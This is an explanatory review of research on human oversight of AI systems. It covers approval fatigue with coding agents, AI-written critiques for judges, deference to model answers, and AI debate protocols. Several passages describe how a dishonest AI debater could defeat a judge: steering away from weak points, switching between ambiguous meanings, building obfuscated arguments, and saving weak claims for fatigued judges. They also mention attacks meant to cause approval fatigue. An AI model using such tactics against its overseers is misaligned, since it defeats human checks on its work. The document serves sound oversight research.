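In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. Attention fades over a long run of requests. Over months, people also lose the skills they need to spot a mistake, because the agent does the work that kept those skills sharp. Training could make both problems worse, because a tired overseer tends to approve a fluent, confident explanation without checking it, and a developer who treats approvals as a sign of success will teach agents to produce more such explanations. AI debaters trained on tired judges' decisions could likewise learn to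 sound fluent and confident.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing research and collected no new data. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This is a fair point about agents but a weaker one about debate, where the judge evaluates a finished transcript. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem because tired people don't read them closely. This applies to debate too, since a transcript is a long explanation that the judge has to read.

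Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were tired, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, so they seem willing to object when they have something substantial to read, though a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste.

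Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of when they appeared in the session.

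This is the best evidence that people get worse at overseeing AI systems as a session goes on, but it has weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic used the results to justify making its automated check the default.

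Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The rarity of dangerous commands probably matters more. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A permission request may also give the reviewer too little information, whereas in a debate an opponent would have pointed out the danger.

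Other studies suggest that people who tire of approvals often give up checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which spares people hundreds of requests in a session. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Habit, tiredness and deadlines all seem to have contributed, but the approval records don't show which was the cause.

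### Sending judges fewer cases

If reviewers' attention is limited, asking them to check fewer requests could make oversight safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has already approved 300. The second reviewer has more chances to catch a malicious action but is more likely to approve it without checking carefully.

Filtering an agent's actions before a human reviews them helps only if the filter passes on enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 gets tired and catches 30% of the dangerous ones, or three. If a filter passes on only 200 actions, including eight dangerous ones, the reviewer stays more alert. If the reviewer then catches 60% of the eight, that is about five. But if the filter passes on only four dangerous actions, the reviewer catches two or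 three at the same rate, which is no better than having no filter.

Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful answers either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote standing rules about which actions needed their approval. They saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task than people using other designs, but approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 themselves. Their rules determined which requests they saw, so they may already have been inclined to allow these actions.

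An adversary could also tire people out on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An AI debater that knows how many cases the judge has already decided could similarly exploit fatigue by saving its weakest claims for the end of the day. It is easy to keep the case count from debaters.

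### Setting the workload

The studies' results differ partly because the participants had different reasons to care. Experienced nurses and radiologists with real patients kept performing well, while paid testers with nothing at stake did not. Contractors who judge debates to produce training data are probably more like the testers, while an expert deciding whether to act on one important answer is probably more like the nurses.

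A reasonable starting point is a session of 45 to 60 minutes, enough for seven to ten debates of 900 words, followed by a break of about ten minutes. Three or four sessions a day would give 20 to 40 verdicts. No experiment supports these exact numbers, but Broukhim and colleagues' audio sessions averaged 47 minutes without any drift in the ratings, and the nurses' results suggest that a full day need not be harmful. A limit in minutes is better than a limit in cases because a long or spoken debate tires the judge more than a short written one.

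Breaks are a precaution, since Andersson and colleagues found no difference between decisions made before and after them. They may do more for the judge's comfort than for accuracy. A ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work uses up a sixth of the paid time. That expense is easier to justify when one wrong verdict could cause serious harm than when an organisation needs thousands of verdicts and could spend the money on a second judge.

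The software should pick each judge's next case at random, so that nobody can leave the long ones until later. When an experiment compares protocols, each judge should see them mixed together. If everyone judged ten debates and then ten consultancies, tiredness would make debate look better than it is. Practice can have the opposite effect. Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so the judges had more experience by then. Judges were still more accurate with debate, and practice may have made its lead look smaller.

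When cases are about the same document, one debate can reveal evidence that helps with the next. Michael and colleagues therefore let each person judge only one question per story. Outside an experiment, remembering an earlier case usually helps the judge, and giving one judge all the cases about a document saves reading time. However, a mistake about the document in the first case may carry over into all the others.

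If judges mostly see correct answers, adding some cases with known faults makes errors less rare and gives them a reason to keep looking. Adding too many could make them suspicious of good answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving judges a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss these faults. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could misuse it to rate employees. Judges are more likely to accept the checks if a missed fault leads to a paid break and doesn't affect their wages.

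Paying judges per case encourages them to hurry, which matters more when someone judges all day. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a task that they expected to take 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. A judge who took the full 15 minutes and was always right would earn $20 an hour, while one who took half as long and guessed would earn $38. An hourly wage should cover breaks and come without a quota of cases. Because it rewards people for working long hours, the employer should set the daily limit rather than the judges.

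## Giving the judge AI-written critiques

In the dispute over surgical gloves, a note that the answer doesn't take schedule 3 into account saves the purchasing manager a long search. But a critique can also describe a fault that doesn't exist, and a judge who checks it loses time and may miss a real fault elsewhere in the answer.

Dismissing a false criticism can take longer than confirming a real fault. The manager only has to read schedule 3 to check the claim that it suspends clause 12. The claim that the answer "conflicts with other terms of the contract" doesn't specify which terms, so the manager would have to read the whole contract to be sure it was false. Critiques therefore save the most time when each point includes a quote and a page number.

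### The price of false alarms

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, built AI checkers for short video advertisements that other models had generated from product listings. One checker compares each scene with the catalogue photos and flags scenes where the product looks wrong. They tested it on scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. At its normal setting, the checker caught nearly all the faulty scenes, but only 46% of its flags were right. A stricter setting raised that to 71%, but the checker then caught only 15 of 29 faulty scenes.

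Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to check each flag. The reported rates then imply roughly these totals for 120 scenes:

| | Normal setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to check | 56 | 21 |
| Real faults found | 26 | 15 |
| False alarms | 30 | 6 |
| Faults missed | 3 | 14 |
| Minutes of checking | 112 | 42 |
| Minutes per real fault | 4.3 | 2.8 |

The strict setting takes less checking time per fault on average, but choosing between the settings depends on how long the extra faults take to find. Switching from strict to normal finds 11 more faults and adds 70 minutes of checking, or about 6.4 minutes per extra fault. The strict setting would be better if a reviewer could find those faults unaided in five minutes each, but if an unaided search takes half an hour, the normal setting is worth its false alarms. Agarwaal and colleagues preferred the normal setting because a missed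 fault can reach customers.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, made the opposite choice for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In their formula, the value of showing someone a possible bug is

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

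where *p* is the chance that the bug is real, *S* is what the person saves by learning of it, *V* is the cost of checking, and *F* is the further damage a false alarm does, such as an unnecessary change. Suppose checking takes 2 minutes and a false alarm costs another 5. A bug that would have wasted 30 minutes is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds 20%. A trivial one that would have wasted 3 minutes is worth reporting only above 87.5%. A critic should therefore mention small faults only when it is nearly certain of them.

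Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use in training, where no person reads the output and catching as many mistakes as possible matters more.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that false alarms can outweigh the benefit. In its experiments, LLM judges received a detailed record of how another system had reached its answer. The share of flawed answers that the judges missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct answers they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, the judges would miss 7 fewer flawed answers and reject 105 more correct ones. The record is worthwhile only if missing a flawed answer does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

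### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out faults in such summaries. They asked people to list as many faults as they could in three kinds of summary. The model wrote one kind, and a person wrote the other two, one in good faith and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

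Six people worked on each question, two for each summary. One of the two worked without critiques. The other saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top, and could adopt any of them with a click. Nobody had a time limit.

People with critiques found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They found a fault in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. For the deliberately misleading summaries, the person who had planted the flaw decided which of the reported faults were valid:

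| | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid faults reported per summary (implied) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques led people to report more real faults and more invalid ones. Whether this helps depends on how the reports are used. Someone correcting the summary can ignore an invalid report, but a judge who rejects any answer with a reported fault would reject more good answers. Even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

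Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could sometimes detect a poor summary without stating why it was poor. A critic model's failure to name a flaw is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic task, checking code that ChatGPT had written. So that the bugs would be known, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones and describe each. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

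Contractors also reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people made fewer comments, and partly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

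CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Some contractors therefore started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they were no more thorough but contained fewer invented or trivial faults. The contractors mostly acted as a filter, often deleting comments and less often adding any. According to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*, OpenAI says people with the critic's help assessed code better than people without it in 60% of cases.

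McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how many faults the critic raised. They generated 28 critiques of each answer and selected the one with the highest value of *R* + *λH*, where *R* is a model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique and *H* is the number of passages it criticises. A higher *λ* gives a longer critique that reports more real bugs and more imaginary ones. They did not know which value of *λ* would help people most, because they would have had to collect a separate set of training data for each value to find out.

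In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. Whenever it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the critique made no great difference. When second reviewers checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and reading a critique may have made the reviewers harsher.

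### Looking where the critique points

People who start from a critique may stop searching elsewhere. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 professional developers review code, either from scratch or starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. They reported less severe issues and more trivial ones than developers who started from scratch. They saved no time, because they had to check ChatGPT's comments.

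This doesn't always happen. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company that introduced an AI reviewer and saw the average number of human comments fall only from 0.31 to 0.28, not a significant change. However, people were making few comments to begin with.

Agarwaal and colleagues measured how much their checkers changed what reviewers reported. With the flags on screen, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When two people reviewed the same advertisements without flags, they marked it as wrong in an average of 26%. Reviews with flags took longer, at a median of 4.1 minutes against 2.9, but the extra time doesn't explain the gap. In reviews without flags that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, people still marked the product as wrong in only 35% of scenes.

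One person reviewed the same advertisements with and without flags, two weeks apart. Without flags, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the advertisements and 12% in the last third, while the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the rate was 61% at the start and 59% at the end. Critiques might therefore protect judges against fatigue, but a tired reviewer who accepted most flags without checking them would produce the same steady rate.

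Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent labels for the reviewed advertisements, so they could not tell how many of the extra marks were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags, although only 46% of flags had been right in the earlier test. Some of this acceptance may have been misplaced trust, but the advertisements probably contained more faults than the test scenes, which would make more of the flags right.

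*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts trust AI help when they shouldn't. Experts rated teaching videos with help from a panel of LLM judges, and the researchers planted errors in some of the panel's output. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct output. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than the false negatives (40%). Even so, the panel's help reduced the average error in their ratings from 0.87 points to 0.73. AI help can therefore be useful even when people miss most of its errors, provided that it makes few of them.

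Giving every judge the same critique may also make them think alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four readers may have agreed only because they adopted the same critic's opinion, so their agreement doesn't necessarily mean their scores are reliable.

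### Answering alone or deferring

A judge can score well with an AI system's help without evaluating its output. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested that some of the gain came simply from people answering on their own when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

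Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right on 70% of all the questions. Working alone, this person would guess the rest and score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. If they accepted the model's answers to the rest instead, they would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. That is higher than either the person or the model would score alone, even though the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they didn't know.

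The strategy stops working as models improve. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, and the person relies on their own judgment for the 30% of answers they think they know but is mistaken about 5% of those. The combined score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98 = 97.1%, slightly below the 98% they would get by accepting every answer.

The evidence comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that test factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. Hard questions could also explain it, since people ask more when they are unsure and are also more likely to be wrong. On QuALITY, where people had five minutes with a long story and could not have known the answer beforehand,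 the number of messages made no difference. People also beat the model there, so the strategy can't explain all of Bowman and colleagues' results.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a language model and answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly.

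On average, participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion. Half of them only talked to the model, and afterwards they were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75%. The other half first read arguments by the model for both possible answers. After the discussion, they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it is encouraging for debate, since those are the cases where oversight matters.

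In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. A more capable or deliberately deceptive model would probably leave fewer contradictions for people to notice.

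In the main experiment, people had far more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final verdict. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Unlike an ordinary critique, the list didn't identify errors in the answer.

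People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Among the first 67 participants, the list made people significantly less accurate (72% against 74%). For the remaining 39, the researchers had revised the instructions and added a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, and the list made no significant difference.

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

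Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only if a search would probably have found one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should then be

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 81\%$$

confident. Averaged over all the wrong answers, though, confidence should fall to about 57%, because the exposed ones drop to zero. In the experiment the average rose, so people seem to have read too much into finding nothing. They weren't completely uncritical, since they moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

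The lists were also poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the rest would have used up much of the 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues did not test debate over several rounds and do not take their results as evidence against it. They also expect that expert judges might do better.

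### Should the judge decide first?

Judges might defer less if they commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments answered first and still deferred. Most of them knew little about the questions, so they may have had no firm view to defend.

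Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the remedy on people with relevant training. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system that was supposedly 96% accurate. In fact, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw its recommendation before hearing each recording. The others classified the recording themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

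Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who decided before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, and people who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign of the expected benefit from deciding first.

People who decided before seeing the recommendation did not become significantly less accurate in their first answers as the system got worse. In the last three blocks, these unaided answers were better than the final answers people gave with the system's help. People often gave up a correct first answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the system's claimed accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust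 in the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable.

A system that goes from 90% to zero within 40 cases is an extreme test. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong, so the results there don't reflect only the bad recommendations. The most important difference from a critique is that the system gave only a verdict, with no quote or reason for a participant who disagreed to check.

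Recording a judge's first view is still worthwhile when it takes only a few seconds, because it shows whether critiques correct more verdicts than they make wrong. But it shouldn't be the main safeguard against deference. The manager with the 400-page contract would need hours of reading to form a first view.

### What to put in a critique

The content of the help may matter more than its timing. Jain and colleagues had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the checker was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers gave people those 280 sentences, with ten forms of help, and used the checker's verdict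 for the rest.

Showing people the checker's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and the quotes it had selected helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that help, accuracy across all the sentences reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right on about 85% of the difficult ones. (Some of the improvement over 71.3% may have come from practice or from different raters.)

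This suggests that a critique should give the judge the relevant passage and a short statement of the possible problem, but no overall verdict or confidence score. The manager would see "Schedule 3 suspends clause 12 for equipment until 2029", with the page number, rather than "This answer is wrong (95% confident)". Three or four points are probably enough, starting with the most serious. At its usual setting, CriticGPT criticised about four passages, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the critic's first message provided most of the benefit of debate.

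The software should make rejecting a point as easy as accepting it. Reviewers in Agarwaal and colleagues' study could do either with one click, but accepting a flag also filled in part of their answer. A safer design would open the quoted passage automatically and let the judge write or select the conclusion separately. Asking the judge to check one important part of the answer that the critique doesn't mention would also make it harder for the critic to steer the whole review.

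Judges also need to know what an empty critique means. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. "No faults found in clauses 1 to 40" is more useful than "No faults found" because the judge can see which parts nobody has checked.

The best form of help may change as judges gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that as people got better at checking facts, even quotes and search results stopped helping, and more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Help that works in a pilot with new judges could therefore make the same judges less accurate later. Giving experienced judges some cases with critiques and some without, then comparing their accuracy, would help detect this.

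## Debate formats that leave the judge one small point to check

A judge can let the debaters narrow their dispute to a single claim and then check only that claim, instead of reading the whole debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of two AI systems arguing over a complicated change to a program. If they narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is in use, the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

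### Free-form debates at OpenAI

OpenAI's original proposal already had the debaters take turns making short statements. In the second half of 2019, a team there tested the idea with people in all the roles. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. It was also quicker to test than a small improvement over a baseline.

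The debaters knew physics and argued before judges who did not. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer against another who defended a worse one.

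At first, debaters wrote free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and Mechanical Turk workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour.

More time did not solve the problem because the dishonest debater could steer the debate away from the weak point in their argument. When one honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density were uneven, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that even very close reading might not be enough. If two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, they can tell which alleged mistake to examine, but a listener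 who doesn't know physics can't.

### Narrowing the dispute by rule

The team therefore wrote rules that made the debaters settle on one point. The version that Barnes and colleagues found most promising works like this:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims. The position and the claims together can have at most 250 characters, or about 45 words.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again with a limit of 250 characters.
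3. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. This continues until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge decides the final round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The debater says that there are five up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10. In the next round, the dishonest debater splits the supposed five into three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one between 5 and 10. The judge now has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10, and finds that 7 is the only prime.

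The rules must also specify who chooses the objection for the next round. To be cautious, the team at first let the dishonest debater choose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later rule under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. A debater who knows where the mistake is can recover those points by exposing it, while one who is only stalling loses a few points each time.

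The final round contains at most 1,000 characters of arguments and objections, which take less than a minute to read. But the judge may need to read earlier rounds to understand the last claim. After five rounds the full record could reach 5,000 characters, nearly as long as a 900-word debate, so the format saves much reading only if the judge can ignore most of the earlier rounds.

The verdict also depends on claims the judge has not checked. In the example, the judge never tests the claim that there are four primes between 10 and 20, and has to trust that the opponent would have attacked it if it were false. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript should convince a judge only if the judge assumes the unchallenged answers are correct. That assumption is reasonable if the opponent is capable and wants to win, but not if the opponent is weak or has overlooked the best objection.

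### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Short messages gave dishonest debaters a new way to avoid refutation, which was to use ambiguous terms. In one debate about a floating iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over.

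The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and both the ice and the air when the opponent attacked the claim about spilling. Each round dealt with only one of the claims, so the judge might never notice the switch. The honest debater could try to explain it, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably within the 250-character limit. Judges also could not simply penalise vague wording, because the limit forced the honest debater to be vague too.

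Their solution was cross-examination. Software can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers "the ice alone", the opponent attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers differ when it is asked several times, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

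The same method works in the dispute about primes. The honest debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime is 7.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested bringing in a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed claim, or going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. They thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but they did not report how often judges were right under the new rules, so we don't know how close judges' accuracy came to 90%.

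### Arguments too large for anyone to check

All of these rules rely on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is, which is not always the case. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, and was confident that the distances had to be equal because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

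In what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side can locate. One method is to support a false answer with two claims, exactly one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but has to guess which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so an opponent who guesses at every step has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

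The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, which already contained about 30 claims when less than half of each was finished. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

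Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for mistakes, or that still hold with a few mistakes in them. Their evidence for the problem is mainly examples. Barnes told Filan that the team had written and reviewed arguments with this problem, but had not firmly shown in experiments that debaters could win with them.

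### How little a judge could read in theory

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate a judge has to read if the honest side always makes the best possible moves. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits (single 0s and 1s) a judge can read, from the transcript and the data in question combined, and still be guaranteed to reach a correct verdict. The debaters can write as much as they like.

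Their proof represents the question as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. (If Alice has written 1 as the final output, Bob can simply point to that.)
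3. The judge reads the number of the gate, the output that Alice gave for it and its two inputs, then checks whether they fit the rule for that gate.

If the true output is 1, Alice can't write 0 at the end without breaking a rule somewhere, because correct steps from the input would lead to 1. Bob can point to the broken rule. If the true output is 0 and Alice has filled in every gate correctly, Bob has nothing to find. Identifying one gate among *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, and the output and two inputs take three more:

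$$\text{debate query complexity} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate (log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9) and three to check it, or 23 in total. For a billion gates, the total is only 33.

The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits.

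Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is a little too optimistic, because harder problems can need larger circuits. If the number of gates were the cube of the input's length, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

### Why a bit is not a minute

Twenty-three bits is less than three typed letters take up in a computer, but the bit count is a poor guide to how long a person would need to check the point. Someone can read "gate 483,112" in a second or two and check an AND gate almost as fast. Deciding whether a disposable glove counts as equipment under a supply contract might take five minutes, and checking one step of a medical argument might take an hour.

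A gate also makes sense on its own, because everyone knows its rule in advance, but a sentence from the middle of an argument is often unclear without the rest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Giving each judge more context should help, but it would mean more reading.

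The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, since Alice has to write out the whole computation and Bob has to find the mistake. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written in steps a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own version is short. The debaters then have to explore one path through an argument that nobody has written out, and hidden mistakes become a problem again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their result holds when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

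The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. A real judge who gets 5% of these checks wrong would get about 5% of the verdicts wrong, even with perfect debaters. That error rate may be acceptable, and keeping it that low is a major advantage of leaving the judge only one check.

### How mistakes add up over several checks

Suppose a verdict is right only if the judge gets ten checks right, and each check independently has a 5% chance of going wrong. The chance of getting all ten right is

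$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To get all ten checks right 90% of the time, a judge would need to be about 99% accurate on each, assuming mistakes are independent. They rarely are. At 95% accuracy per check, the judge would get all ten right in 95% of cases if the same cases caused the mistakes on every check, but in only 50% if no case caused more than one mistake.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses reviews that need several checks. One AI system defends a claim, and a person asks for details and tests them. A failed check leads to rejection, and the person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. Let *c* be the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, *e* the chance that a correctly done check exposes a false claim, and *a* the chance that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer. If these stay the same for all *n* checks, then

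$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le (1-ce)^n, \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge (ac)^n$$

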